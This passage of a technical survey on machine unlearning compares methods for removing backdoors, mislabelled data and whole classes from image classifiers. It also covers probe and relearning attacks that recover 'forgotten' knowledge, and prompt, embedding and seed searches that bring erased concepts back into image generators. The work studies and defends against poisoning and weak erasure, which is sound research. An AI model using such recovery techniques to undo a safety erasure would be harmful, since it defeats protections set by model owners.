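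Researchers had already removed some backdoors by pruning a small number of weights, which supports this account. But the two tests differ in more than how concentrated the damage is. With half of the cats and dogs mislabelled, the labels contain no information about which animal is which, so the confused model may have no correct knowledge for SSD to uncover, whereas the backdoored model has learned to recognise ships from thousands of clean pictures.

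That difference can't be the full explanation, because SSD also failed on CIFAR-10 when the researchers swapped 2,500 labels, which left three quarters of the cats and dogs correctly labelled. The size of the forget set may also have affected the ratios. The CIFAR-10 confusion test had ten times as many bad images as the backdoor test, and an average over fewer images is more likely to be extreme by chance. The ratios are good evidence that a backdoor can be concentrated in a few weights, but weaker evidence that concentration alone determines whether SSD works.

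### Potion and the cost of SSD

*Potion* (Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup, 2024) traced SSD's loss of accuracy to two causes, one of which is error in the ratio that SSD uses to select weights. When a weight's importance for all the training data is close to zero, a small error in estimating that importance can greatly change the ratio. For example, if the true importance is 0.001 but the estimate is 0.0001, the ratio is ten times too high, and SSD may dampen a weight that the model needs.

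Potion, their variant of SSD, is less sensitive to such outliers. It starts from the label-free version of SSD but replaces ‖*f*(*x*)‖², the squared size of the model's output, with ‖*f*(*x*)‖. The two are related by

∂‖*f*(*x*)‖²/∂θᵢ = 2‖*f*(*x*)‖ · ∂‖*f*(*x*)‖/∂θᵢ,

so squaring gives extra influence to examples that produce large outputs. In a small simulation, removing the square made extreme importance values less common.

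The other cause was the search for settings, in which the earlier benchmark rewarded SSD for every changed prediction on the identified poison. But about a tenth of those images really belonged to class zero, so a repaired model should still give them that label. Schoepf and colleagues suspect that SSD had to damage the model to change those predictions, which could explain occasional accuracy losses of up to 20 points.

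Accuracy on the training data is also misleading. Once the backdoor is gone, the model gives the undetected poisoned images their true labels, which count as errors because the recorded labels are wrong. Potion therefore tracks how often the model still gives the *identified* images their false label. It lowers the selection threshold α step by step, dampening more weights each time, and stops when that rate falls to 20% of its original value.

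The table gives averages over CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with three amounts of poison. The first two columns also average over cases where the owner has identified from 10% to 100% of the poisoned images, while the last two cover an owner who has found only one. "Healed" means accuracy on images with the trigger, as a percentage of the accuracy of a model retrained without poison.

| Method | Healed | Change in accuracy (points) | Healed, one image found | Change in accuracy, one image found (points) |
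|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potion | 93.7% | −1.4 | 68.0% | −1.3 |
| SSD with Potion's search | 87.5% | −3.8 | 18.2% | 0.0 |
| SSD | 83.4% | −5.7 | 18.2% | 0.0 |
| Retraining | 40.7% | 0.0 | 19.5% | +0.1 |
| No unlearning | 18.2% | 0.0 | 18.2% | 0.0 |

Potion reduced the average accuracy loss from 5.68% to 1.41% and removed more of the backdoor. The new search improved SSD even without the change to the importance formula, so part of the damage in the earlier benchmark came from how the researchers chose SSD's settings. On CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned images, Potion took about 11 seconds, including its search, compared with 141 seconds for retraining.

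With one known image, the amount Potion healed varied widely, with a standard deviation of 14.6 points. But one image is often enough to locate most of a backdoor, which is further evidence that a few weights store it. Schoepf and colleagues also found that methods based on SSD were more stable in the larger network they used for CIFAR-100. They suggest that the extra weights make it easier to isolate the relevant ones.

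### How regular the corruption is

Potion's tests cover only backdoors. *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues, 2025) compares methods on a wider range of corruption. The team included SCRUB's co-author Triantafillou and two of SSD's developers. The paper arranges unlearning tasks by what share of the bad data the owner has found and how regular the corruption is.

A corruption is regular if a model that learns some of the bad examples makes the same mistake on others. To measure this, an experimenter can leave out one bad example with its wrong label *y*, train models on varying numbers of the other bad examples, and record how often they predict *y* for the one left out. The rate is high for a backdoor, because the models learn the trigger from the other images. It is low for random wrong labels, because the false label on one frog doesn't help predict the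 false label on another. The rate for confusion between two classes falls in between.

Retraining fails abruptly on backdoors because the corruption is regular. The model needs only a few remaining examples to learn the connection between the trigger and the label, which it then applies to every image with the trigger. Random wrong labels left in the retain set mostly harm the model's answers on those images. Retraining therefore improves more gradually with irregular corruption as the owner finds more of the bad data.

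On this map, SCRUB does well when the owner has found nearly all of the bad data and fails when much of it remains in the retain set. SSD isn't on the map because Schoepf and colleagues replaced it with Potion. Potion works on backdoors at every share of identified bad data on the map, but it fails badly on less regular corruption even when the owner has found every bad example.

This table averages results over the three kinds of corruption and over runs in which 10% to 100% of the corrupted images were identified. The network was a reduced ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 corrupted images. The combined score is the product of the other two measures, averaged across runs.

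| Method | Corrupted images labelled correctly | Accuracy on clean test images | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| REM | 81.2% | 90.5% | 73.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 64.0% | 87.0% | 55.5% |
| Retraining | 53.6% | 90.5% | 48.5% |
| SCRUB | 47.1% | 90.7% | 42.7% |
| Potion | 49.4% | 53.1% | 36.2% |
| No unlearning | 35.3% | 89.9% | 31.7% |

Potion's low accuracy on clean images is partly due to its stopping rule. Potion keeps dampening weights until the model stops giving the wrong labels. If no small group of weights stores those labels, this also ruins much of what the model learned correctly. SSD with a fixed threshold would not necessarily dampen as many weights, so Potion's position on the map may exaggerate the damage that SSD would cause.

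These results support the idea that SSD works on concentrated damage, but SSD and its variants seem best at removing a pattern that the forgotten examples share, such as a trigger or, in the earlier experiments, a whole class. Foster and colleagues designed SSD to remove the model's memory of *individual* examples from specialised weights, so it should also work on a thousand unrelated wrong labels. Yet Potion fails on them, perhaps because averaging importance over the forget set hides weights that matter to only one example.

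Example-tied dropout is a training method that gives each training example some neurons of its own and discards those neurons after training. This removes much of the effect of random wrong labels, but it doesn't remove a backdoor, because the model learns the backdoor in the neurons that all examples share.

### How REM redirects the corruption

REM adapts this idea to an already trained model. It first adds new neurons to the network, then trains the original part to stop giving the wrong labels on the identified examples. This step does not use the retain set, which could bring the corruption back, but it reduces accuracy.

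To repair the damage, REM trains on all the data, including the undetected bad examples. Every example passes through the original neurons and some of the new ones. The identified bad examples all use the same group of new neurons, while each of the other examples uses a random group. REM also continues to push the original neurons away from the wrong labels. The new neurons are meant to learn the corruption, so that deleting them at the end removes it.

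In a backdoor test where half of the poisoned data had been identified, the original part of the network at first gave the false label to 99% of the poisoned images. After five epochs, it did so for about 10%, the rate expected from guessing among ten classes.

Removing the redirection lowered the combined score only from 73.4% to 69.8%, with standard errors of 1.4 and 1.9 points, so the ablation does not clearly support Schoepf and colleagues' claim that redirection is essential. Most of REM's advantage over the other methods therefore seems to come from repairing the model on the retain set while continuing to push it away from the identified errors. SCRUB also combines these two aims, but its final epochs train on the retain set, where undetected poison can restore the backdoor.

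### When the owner has found all the poison

Unlearning is easier when every corrupted example has been identified, but some methods still fail. *MUBox* (Li, Thuraisingham and Wei, 2025) tested 23 methods on CIFAR-10 with up to 5,000 corrupted images, all of them identified. SCRUB and SSD both neutralised a backdoor and kept the model accurate. When labels had been flipped between pairs of classes, SCRUB was among the most effective methods. SSD stopped the model from giving the wrong labels but reduced its test accuracy.

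Methods that did well on privacy tests did not reliably remove the backdoor. Masked Small Gradients and Convolution Transpose, the two competition entries that had resisted U-LiRA in *Deep Unlearn*, left it working in many cases. Li and colleagues used the settings from each method's original paper, so better tuning might have helped.

Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, 2024) tested subtler kinds of poison on image classifiers and language models. Some made the model misclassify particular inputs, while others reduced its overall accuracy. They gave eight unlearning methods all of the poisoned examples and a fairly large computing budget. No method undid every attack, and success on one task did not guarantee success on another.

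One of their tests detects leftover influence even when the model's answers are normal. They add random noise *ξ* to some training images and keep a record of it. After unlearning, they calculate the gradient *g* of the model's loss with respect to the pixels of each original image, and then the score

*I* = ⟨*g*, *ξ*⟩ / (*ε*‖*g*‖),

where ⟨*g*, *ξ*⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries and *ε* is the standard deviation of the noise. If the model is independent of the noise, the scores follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation one. Training on the noisy images shifts the mean above zero, and perfect unlearning would bring it back.

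With 500 noisy images, chance alone would move the average score by only about 1/√500, or 0.045, so even a small remaining influence is visible. The test needs one trained model, while U-LiRA needs hundreds. But the test works only for data the tester altered before training, so it can check an unlearning method but can't show whether a model has forgotten someone's ordinary photograph.

### When the forget set includes clean data

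A detector that finds most of the poison may also flag many clean examples. *Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) starts from one test image that the model gets wrong because of the poison. It estimates how much each training example contributed to the error, then changes the test image and its label in various ways. It flags an example as poisoned if its estimated contribution consistently falls sharply after these changes.

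For CIFAR-100 with a faint trigger spread across the whole image, the detector found all 125 poisoned images. But only 2.9% of the images it flagged were poisoned, which implies a forget set of about 4,300 images, nearly all clean. SCRUB and SSD removed the poison in these experiments but reduced the model's accuracy considerably. Retraining and fine-tuning removed it with little loss of accuracy, because a model can be trained well without a few thousand clean images.

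These results reverse the ranking from *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, where retraining and fine-tuning did badly against backdoors, because the detector here flags too many clean examples instead of missing poisoned ones. Retraining works well even if the owner removes too many examples, but it fails if much of the poison remains. SSD can work when the forget set omits poisoned examples, but when the set is mostly clean, it may dampen weights that the model needs for ordinary images.

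Which poisoned examples are found can matter more than how many. Li and colleagues also tested Witches' Brew, an attack that makes tiny changes to training images and leaves their labels correct. On CIFAR-10, their detector found only 19.4% of the poisoned images, yet retraining without the flagged images reduced the attack's success rate to zero. When they removed the other 80.6% instead, the attack still succeeded every time. Benchmarks that choose the identified examples at random can't show this effect. Li and colleagues recommend testing unlearning methods on the faint, image-wide trigger, because it survives unless the owner finds nearly all of the poison.

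## What remains inside classifiers after unlearning

Tests on poisoned models, like tests of accuracy on forgotten data, evaluate a classifier's predictions. But a classifier makes each prediction in two stages. Most of its layers turn an image into a list of numbers, called features. The final layer has a list of weights for each class, and it computes the class's score by multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results. The model predicts the class with the highest score.

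An unlearning method can therefore reduce accuracy on a class to zero by changing only the final layer, as Golatkar and colleagues did deliberately with their shallow method. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* examines whether methods meant to change earlier layers also end up changing mainly the final one.

### How the final layer can hide a class

When a classifier has trained until it makes almost no errors on its training data, its features tend to form a simple pattern called neural collapse. Each class's image features cluster around their average, the class mean. The means of different classes lie as far apart as possible, and each class's weights in the final layer point in the same direction as its mean.

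Suppose a network with two features classifies photographs as dogs, cats or lorries. The three class means are then vectors of length one, 120 degrees apart. The dot product of a class mean with itself is 1, and its dot product with either of the others is −½. A typical photograph of a dog therefore scores 1 for "dog" and −½ for each of the other classes.

Reversing the weights for "dog" gives the same photograph scores of −1 for "dog" and −½ for "cat" and "lorry", so the model never answers "dog". A photograph of a cat still scores 1 for "cat", compared with ½ for "dog" and −½ for "lorry", so the model still classifies it correctly. Accuracy on dogs falls to zero, but the features of every photograph are unchanged.

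The researchers prove that unlearning can arrive at much the same solution. They start with a collapsed network, hold its features fixed, and minimise a loss that rewards correct answers on the retained classes and wrong answers on the forgotten one, as NegGrad+ does. If *μ*_f is the mean of the forgotten class and *μ*ᵢ the mean of a retained class, the new weights are

*w*_f = −(1 − γ)*μ*_f and *w*ᵢ ∝ α*μ*ᵢ + β*μ*_f,

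where α, β and γ lie between zero and one. The forgotten class's weights now point directly away from its mean, while the weights of the other classes shift slightly towards it.

Real unlearning methods can change the features, so the proof shows only that this outcome is possible. But measurements on CIFAR-10 fit it. After unlearning, the weights for the retained classes still pointed roughly towards their class means, while the weights for the forgotten class had moved well away from its mean.

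In a more direct test, the researchers applied each method to a whole ResNet-18 and, separately, to its final layer only. For a single CIFAR-10 class, both versions of SCRUB reduced accuracy on the forgotten class from 94.0% to zero, and the final-layer version kept higher accuracy on the other nine classes (93.1% compared with 91.4%). The final-layer version was less effective on single CIFAR-100 classes, where accuracy on the forgotten class averaged 5.0%, compared with 0.2% for the full version.

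The final-layer version leaves the features unchanged, so a new final layer trained on them would recognise the forgotten class as well as the original model does.

### What probes find in unlearned and retrained models

When SCRUB trains the whole network, the features do change. To measure how much information they still hold, the researchers froze each network and trained a linear probe on all the training data, including the forgotten classes with their correct labels. The table gives the probe's accuracy on test images from the forgotten classes. Without the probe, the SCRUB models recognised between 0% and 5.5% of these images. TinyImageNet is a collection of small photographs in 200 classes.

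| Classes forgotten | Original | Retrained | SCRUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one | 94.0% | 77.4% | 74.8% |
| CIFAR-10, three | 94.0% | 67.3% | 78.2% |
| CIFAR-100, one | 75.0% | 85.2% | 72.4% |
| CIFAR-100, ten | 75.9% | 60.9% | 66.9% |
| TinyImageNet, one | 60.8% | 46.4% | 56.0% |
| TinyImageNet, twenty | 66.1% | 30.4% | 56.9% |

Probe performance is evidence of retained knowledge only where it exceeds performance on the model retrained without the forgotten classes. The retrained model's features, learned from other classes, also separate the forgotten ones well, and for single CIFAR-100 classes the probe even did better on the retrained model than on the original. A comparison with the original model, by which SCRUB seems to have removed little, therefore doesn't show how much knowledge remains.

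By that standard, SCRUB left no excess when it removed a single class from CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. When it removed several classes, the excess was 11 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 6 on CIFAR-100 and 27 on TinyImageNet. The excess was about 10 points for single TinyImageNet classes, but results varied too much between classes for this to mean much.

The larger excess on TinyImageNet comes mainly from a drop in the retrained model's probe accuracy, which falls from 46.4% to 30.4% as the number of missing classes rises from one to twenty, while SCRUB's stays at about 56%. This is likely because a network trained without many classes never develops some of the features that would distinguish them, whereas SCRUB starts from a network that already has those features. On CIFAR-100, the ten classes made up two whole groups of related classes, so the retrained model wasn't trained on any closely related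 classes either.

Some other methods left probe accuracy well above the retrained model's, even when only one class was forgotten. Random labeling trains the model on random labels for the forgotten images, and SalUn does the same but changes only the weights most relevant to those images. On single CIFAR-10 classes, probe accuracy was 92.5% after random labeling and 92.6% after SalUn, compared with 77.4% for the retrained model and 94.0% for the original.

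The result also depends on the probe. When the researchers assigned each image to the class with the nearest mean, they recovered 55.3% of a forgotten CIFAR-10 class after SCRUB and 47.1% after retraining, whereas the linear probe recovered more after retraining. None of these networks, including the retrained ones, comes close to linear guardedness, the condition under which a linear probe does no better than a constant guess.

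### Relearning from five images

The linear probe trains on thousands of labelled images, enough to teach a network the class from scratch. A relearning test that uses very little data is less likely to do this. In *Unlearning's Blind Spots*, Ha, Park and Yoon (2026) assume that someone has the model's weights and five images of the forgotten class. Their test, prototypical relearning, uses the average features of those images to restore the class in the final layer. They count only results that lower accuracy on the retained training images by at most one percentage point.

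They suggest that such a test is realistic for face recognition, because photographs of a person are often easy to find on social media. The company that carried out the unlearning could also run the test, since it has the weights.

A ResNet-18 retrained without one CIFAR-10 class had zero accuracy on that class, but five images raised it to 58.7%. Recovery to about 60% therefore doesn't show that an unlearning method has failed. Accuracy recovered much further after several methods, reaching 83.8% after DELETE, which trains the model to match the original's predictions with the forgotten class left out, and 95.3% after SalUn. It reached almost 100% after Boundary Expand, which moves the forgotten images into an extra class.

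Accuracy can also stay low after a recovery attempt because unlearning damaged the whole model. When the models had to forget ten CIFAR-100 classes, accuracy returned to only 11.7% after SalUn, compared with 44.6% for the retrained model. But SalUn had already reduced accuracy on the retained training images to 22.9%.

Ha and colleagues also tried a more obvious test, briefly fine-tuning each model on a few forgotten images. This recovered little in most cases, even though plots of the features showed that the forgotten class still formed a tight cluster. A model's failure to relearn may therefore reflect a weak test rather than removed knowledge.

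### Relearning without any images

*Source-Free Class Relearning* (Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri, 2026) describes a test that needs even less data. It requires the model's weights and knowledge of which class is missing, but no original images, substitute images or earlier copy of the model. The test trains only the final layer, using artificial feature vectors.

They ran both this test and the five-image one on ResNet-18 models after unlearning with each of ten methods, including SCRUB. The table shows accuracy on test images of the forgotten class, averaged over ten classes for each dataset.

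| Dataset | Model | Before relearning | Five images | No images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Retrained | 0.0% | 10.5% | 32.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | SCRUB | 0.0% | 1.4% | 33.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Retrained | 0.0% | 39.6% | 46.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | SCRUB | 1.0% | 47.2% | 75.0% |
| TinyImageNet | Retrained | 0.0% | 4.2% | 39.4% |
| TinyImageNet | SCRUB | 0.0% | 59.2% | 35.8% |

On CIFAR-100, SCRUB's average accuracy on forgotten classes rose from 1.0% to 75.0% in a test that used no images, with individual classes reaching 57% to 87%. The retrained model reached 46.7% in the same test, so about 28 points of SCRUB's recovery are evidence that it left some knowledge of those classes behind. In the five-image test, SCRUB exceeded the retrained model by about 8 points.

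The other datasets don't show a consistent pattern. On CIFAR-10, SCRUB recovered no more than the retrained model in the five-image test and only half a point more in the test without images. On TinyImageNet, it recovered 55 points more than the retrained model with five images but no more without images, so a model can pass one relearning test and fail another.

Unlearning one class with SCRUB had also reduced CIFAR-100 accuracy on the other classes from 80.0% to 71.1%, which suggests unsuitable settings. When SCRUB removed five or ten classes at once, accuracy on the rest stayed at about 80%, and the test without images recovered nothing. Dehghani and colleagues warn that their test is less reliable with several classes, because matching each artificial vector to a missing class then requires guessing.

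Relearning without images also damages the model. Accuracy on the retained CIFAR-100 classes fell by a further 6 points after SCRUB and by nearly 8 for the retrained model. Dehghani and colleagues account for this with a relearning score,

RS = 2*R*_r*R*_f / (*R*_r + *R*_f),

where *R*_f is the gain in accuracy on the forgotten class and *R*_r is one minus any loss on the retained classes. With the average CIFAR-100 figures, SCRUB has *R*_f = 0.74 and *R*_r = 0.94, for a score of 0.83. The retrained model's figures of 0.47 and 0.92 give 0.62. The difference of 0.21 is the excess.

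Dehghani and colleagues make the most careful use of this control, subtracting the retrained model's score separately for each class. But their main table reports only the largest excess among the ten classes, which is 0.12 for SCRUB on CIFAR-10. The largest of ten differences will usually be positive even if the average is zero. On individual classes, SCRUB scored above the retrained model on five and below it on the other five, with an average difference of less than 0.01. The result for Bad-T is more convincing, since it scored above the retrained model on all ten classes and its accuracy on the forgotten class returned to 96.2% on average.

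It may seem surprising that artificial vectors can restore a class at all. Dehghani and colleagues prove that one training step on them raises the class's score on real images, relative to another class, if

*m*_artificial · *m*_real + *r* > 0,

where the two *m*'s are the average artificial and average real feature vectors and *r* is a correction term. When *r* is small, the two averages only need to point in broadly the same direction. This explains how recovery could begin but doesn't predict how far it goes. In the retrained CIFAR-10 models the two averages pointed in opposing directions for every class, yet accuracy still rose to 32.7%.

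Dehghani and colleagues used a held-out validation set to decide when to stop training, which makes the claim of using no data less certain. Someone without any real images might not stop at such a good point.

Dehghani and colleagues tested whether deleting an unlearned class's output from the final layer prevents relearning. For one CIFAR-10 class, they replaced the missing weights with random ones. After DELETE, accuracy still returned to 95.1%, compared with 94.9% when they used the weights that unlearning had left. After SCRUB, it returned to 17.3% instead of 35.9%, so deleting the output made recovery harder in that case.

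The same relearning test can give very different results in different studies. For a retrained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the five-image test recovered 58.7% in Ha and colleagues' study but only 10.5% in Dehghani and colleagues'. The two studies used different models, and Ha and colleagues tested one class while Dehghani and colleagues averaged over ten. The test also has a setting that trades recovery against damage to the retained classes. A recovery figure is therefore hard to interpret without the figure for a retrained model from the same study.

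Fine-tuning on the retain set alone can also reverse unlearning, as Siddiqui and colleagues showed for individual examples in image classifiers in *From Dormant to Deleted* (2025). General features are less likely to explain this recovery. A retrained model has already learned from the retain set, so further training on the same data should not teach it the labels of examples it never saw.

### Defences that change the features

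*An Illusion of Unlearning?* proposes a defence that stops unlearning methods from succeeding by changing only the final layer. It sets each class's final-layer weights to the current mean of that class's features and recalculates them after every epoch, so an unlearning method can lower the forgotten class's score only by changing the features.

This defence cut the probe's accuracy on a CIFAR-10 class forgotten by SCRUB from 74.8% to 60.7%, below the 77.4% for the retrained model. But the model's own accuracy on the class rose from zero to 33.8%, so users would see without a probe that it still recognised some of the forgotten images. The defence slightly raised accuracy on the other CIFAR-10 classes, but lowered accuracy on the remaining TinyImageNet classes from 65.4% to 61.6% when SCRUB removed one class.

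The researchers say that the defence consistently brings probe accuracy below the retrained model's, but their table contains exceptions. For twenty TinyImageNet classes, probe accuracy was 54.3% for SCRUB with the defence and 30.4% for the retrained model. Falling below the retrained model isn't necessarily an improvement, because a deletion request only requires matching it.

Ha and colleagues' defence, Spotter, adds a loss to make the features of forgotten images less similar to one another, so that an average of five images no longer represents the class. It also trains the model to keep the original model's predictions for inputs near the forgotten images, except those for the forgotten class. Spotter needs no retained data, but it needs the original model and suitable values for two settings.

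Spotter reduced recovery in the five-image test to 0.2% on CIFAR-10 and 3.0% on CIFAR-100, and kept test accuracy on the retained classes almost the same as the original model's. When the scattering was a tenth as strong, accuracy on the forgotten CIFAR-100 classes returned to 88.3%, about twice the retrained model's 44.6%. Adding Spotter to DELETE on CIFAR-10 stopped the recovery almost completely but reduced test accuracy on the retained classes from 94.0% to 92.6%.

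Spotter's main results come from the test it was designed to defeat, which relies on averaging features. A classifier trained on many labelled images might still be able to separate the scattered features.

Ha and colleagues also measure how much unlearning damages predictions near the forgotten class. They make small changes to forgotten images and compare the unlearned model's predictions with the original's, after removing the forgotten class from the original's predictions and rescaling the other probabilities. A larger difference is meant to indicate more damage. On CIFAR-10, the difference was 0.014 for the weaker version of Spotter, 0.023 for the stronger one and 0.238 for the retrained model. The measure therefore favors models that stay close to the original over models that behave as if the forgotten data had never been there.

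### Relearning speed

The probe and relearning results so far do not cover SSD. *The Unseen Threat* compares it with SCRUB on a harder task, in which a ResNet-18 must forget half of the aeroplane photographs in CIFAR-10 and keep the other half. The researchers measured how many epochs of fine-tuning each model needed before its loss on the forgotten images came within 5% of the original model's. They capped fine-tuning at 30 epochs and averaged the results over three runs.

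| Model | Error on forgotten images | Test accuracy | Epochs to relearn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 9.5% | 93.3% | 17.3 |
| SCRUB | 12.5% | 92.7% | over 30 |
| SSD | 66.5% | 88.6% | 7.3 |
| NegGrad+ | 14.0% | 92.0% | 1.0 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 0.0% | 94.3% | 0.2 |

NegGrad+ and SCRUB had similar accuracy, but the NegGrad+ model needed only one epoch to relearn the images it was meant to forget, while the retrained model needed about 17. The NegGrad+ model had evidently kept most of what it had learned about those images.

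SSD changed the classifier's answers too much, yet left information in its weights that made relearning easier. The treated classifier misclassified two thirds of the forgotten aeroplanes, whereas a model retrained without them recognises nine in ten because it learns from the other half of the aeroplanes. The treated classifier also relearned the forgotten aeroplanes in less than half the time the retrained model needed.

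SSD's excess error seems to come from the aeroplanes it was supposed to keep, which make up 2,500 of the 47,500 images in the retain set. If SSD misclassified the same share of these as of the forgotten aeroplanes, and made no other errors, its error on the retain set would be 3.5%, which is what the researchers measured. SSD appears to have weakened the whole aeroplane class because it could not separate the forgotten half from the retained half.

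The SCRUB model relearned more slowly than the retrained model, which doesn't suggest leftover knowledge but doesn't rule it out. The relearning target was demanding because the original model had memorised the images, and its loss on them was probably close to zero. SCRUB may have left the network in a state that makes such a low loss hard to reach. A simple membership attack still found traces of the forgotten images, failing on only 7.1% of them after SCRUB and 5.1% after SSD, compared with 22.5% for the retrained model.

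### Recognising slightly altered images

The main concern of *The Unseen Threat* is a kind of trace that tests on the forgotten images themselves can miss. An unlearned model and a retrained one may give the same answer for a forgotten photograph but different answers for copies with tiny changes to the pixels. If the unlearned model recognises more of these copies, the researchers call the difference residual knowledge. For a forgotten image *x* with label *y*, they define it as the ratio

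Pr[unlearned model labels *x*′ as *y*] / Pr[retrained model labels *x*′ as *y*],

where *x*′ is a randomly altered copy of *x*. If the unlearned model recognises 60 of 100 copies and the retrained model recognises 40, the ratio is 1.5. Any value above one counts as residual knowledge. The retrained control is thus part of the definition, so features that any model would learn from the retain set should not raise the ratio on average.

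The researchers report residual knowledge across existing unlearning methods. It affected more than 7% of the forgotten CIFAR-10 images when the images were altered too slightly for a person to notice. Retrained models also differ from one another, so the 7% figure would be easier to interpret alongside the share found by comparing two retrained models. The ratio of the unlearned model's recognition rate to the retrained model's can also be large when both rates are low. If the unlearned model recognises three in 100 altered copies and the retrained model recognises one, the ratio is 3.

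The researchers prove that some disagreement on altered images is unavoidable even for methods with a formal guarantee. They assume that the guarantee has the (ε, δ) form used in differential privacy and that the two models agree on no more than half of all possible inputs. They then give a minimum probability that the models disagree on an image or on some slightly altered copy of it. That minimum can never exceed

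2δ / (1 − e^−ε).

With typical values of ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, this is about three in 100,000. The theorem therefore rules out perfect agreement but doesn't show that disagreement must be common. The evidence that disagreement matters in practice comes from the experiments.

Their defence, RURK, fine-tunes the model to minimise

mean loss on the retain set − λ · mean loss on altered forgotten images,

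where λ sets the strength of the second term. The full version searches for altered copies that the model still recognises, and a cheaper one uses random alterations. Since the owner has no retrained model, RURK can't aim for a ratio of one. It only makes the unlearned model worse at recognising the copies, and the researchers accept ratios below one as the lesser problem.

In the aeroplane test, RURK misclassified 14.6% of the forgotten images, five points more than the retrained model, and its test accuracy was 0.7 points lower. Like SCRUB, it had not relearned the images after 30 epochs. The membership attack failed on 18.2% of them, compared with 22.5% for the retrained model and 7.1% for SCRUB. In the researchers' theory, protecting against larger alterations weakens the formal guarantee that the unlearned model resembles a retrained one.

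## Whether erased concepts can return in generative models

Relearning tests on classifiers are hard to interpret without a retrained model for comparison, and such a model is rarely available for image generators and language models. Researchers instead try to restore the erased concept in different ways and infer from the results what the weights still contain.

### Two ways a concept can disappear

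If an edited image generator draws a landscape when asked for a dog, the erasure may have only stopped the word "dog" from producing dogs, even if the model can still draw them. Lu and colleagues point out that diffusion models also draw coherent pictures when the prompt is a meaningless string of letters.

Erasure could work in two ways. In *guidance-based avoidance*, the edit disrupts the guidance that would steer generation towards the concept, but the model keeps the ability to draw it. In *destruction-based removal*, the guidance still points towards the concept, but the model has become very unlikely to draw it and produces something similar instead.

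If erasure works by avoidance, so that guidance no longer steers the model to the concept, the model should draw varied pictures, as it does with an empty prompt. If guidance still works but the concept itself is missing, the model should repeatedly draw the same related concept instead. Lu and colleagues made the erasure progressively stronger and measured how far the pictures moved from the original model's. With gradient ascent, which makes the concept's images less likely, the distance grew roughly in proportion to the strength, and the model often settled on one substitute. With ESD, the distance levelled off and the pictures stayed varied. They acknowledge that avoidance could sometimes produce a consistent substitute too.

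### Several routes back to the same concept

Lu and colleagues then tested seven methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using ten objects and three artists' styles. Besides ESD, UCE and gradient ascent, they included three methods that the earlier sections have not described:

- Task Vector trains a copy to draw the concept more often, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction.
- RECE repeatedly applies closed-form edits to remove word embeddings that would bring the concept back.
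- STEREO searches for inputs that restore the concept and trains the model to resist them.

The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased concept. In the first two recovery tests, a program with access to the weights searches for an embedding or a prompt that restores the concept. The third test adds randomness during generation to see whether the model can reach the concept by a different path. In the fourth, the original model starts a picture and the edited model finishes it. The last column gives accuracy on unrelated concepts, where higher is better.

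| Method | Concept's name | Searched embedding | Searched prompt | Added randomness | Unfinished picture | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 26.8% | 21.9% | 62.1% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 21.0% | 30.7% | 54.8% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 16.6% | 27.7% | 36.9% | 70.4% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 7.2% | 13.0% | 45.4% | 71.7% |
| Task Vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 10.3% | 11.0% | 6.1% | 60.4% |
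| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 3.7% | 1.1% | 21.2% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 6.5% | 2.7% | 3.2% | 52.2% |

All seven methods appear to work when the prompt is the concept's name. With the searched embedding, the concept returned in 71.2% of pictures after UCE but only 0.6% after gradient ascent. The three most resistant methods also did the most damage to unrelated concepts. General damage makes every object harder to recognise, which could explain some of their resistance, but not most of it. After gradient ascent, the classifier still recognised unrelated concepts in about half of the pictures and the erased concept in almost none.

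No single test was enough to show that a concept had been erased. RECE resisted the prompt found by search much better than ESD did, but it often completed a picture of the erased concept that the original model had begun. STEREO did this less often, but still more often than its other results would suggest. Adding randomness sometimes brought back an erased church after both searches had failed, even in models erased with gradient ascent or STEREO.

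The unfinished picture is weaker evidence than the searches, because the original model may already have put part of the concept into it. A test in which the edited model fills in a missing part of an image has a similar problem. The classifier was given the whole image, including the part that already showed the concept, and its accuracy stayed above 60% for every method. In a more informative measure, which scored only the filled-in area, the match with the concept's name fell from 29.5 for the original model to 22.7 for STEREO, but only to 26.9 for UCE. Task Vector, which had resisted the searched embedding, still filled in recognisable parts of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*.

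The randomness test's scoring also favors finding the concept, because Lu and colleagues ran the test several times and kept the picture that best matched it. But ESD and UCE models still produced the concept in 13% to 21% of pictures when standard generation programs added some randomness, compared with almost none when generation was deterministic. An evaluator who tests only deterministic generation could therefore miss a failure that ordinary users would encounter.

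To support the test, Lu and colleagues sketch a proof that added noise gives the model a positive probability of drawing the concept. They assume that traces of the concept remain, so the proof can't establish that they do. The probability could also be too small to matter.

### Reproducing particular images

Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024) test erasure differently in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*. They assume that the examiner has the edited model's weights and a captioned picture of the erased concept. The examiner looks for a seed, the random noise from which generation starts, that makes the model reproduce the picture.

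The study covered nine erasure methods, including ESD and UCE, and six concepts, although not every method had a model for every concept. Each model reproduced the pictures well, with an average peak signal-to-noise ratio of at least 25 decibels, which corresponds to a typical error of no more than about 6% of the full brightness range.

Exact reproduction alone would prove little if it needed a bizarre seed, so they also measured how likely the seeds were. Stable Diffusion 1.4 draws each of a seed's 16,384 numbers from a standard normal distribution, which gives a seed *z* a negative log-likelihood of

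½‖*z*‖² + a constant.

For each group of images, they compared the distribution of these values with the distribution for random seeds, using the earth mover's distance, which measures how far one distribution must shift to become the other. Their score is

(distance for images of the erased concept) / (distance for ordinary images).

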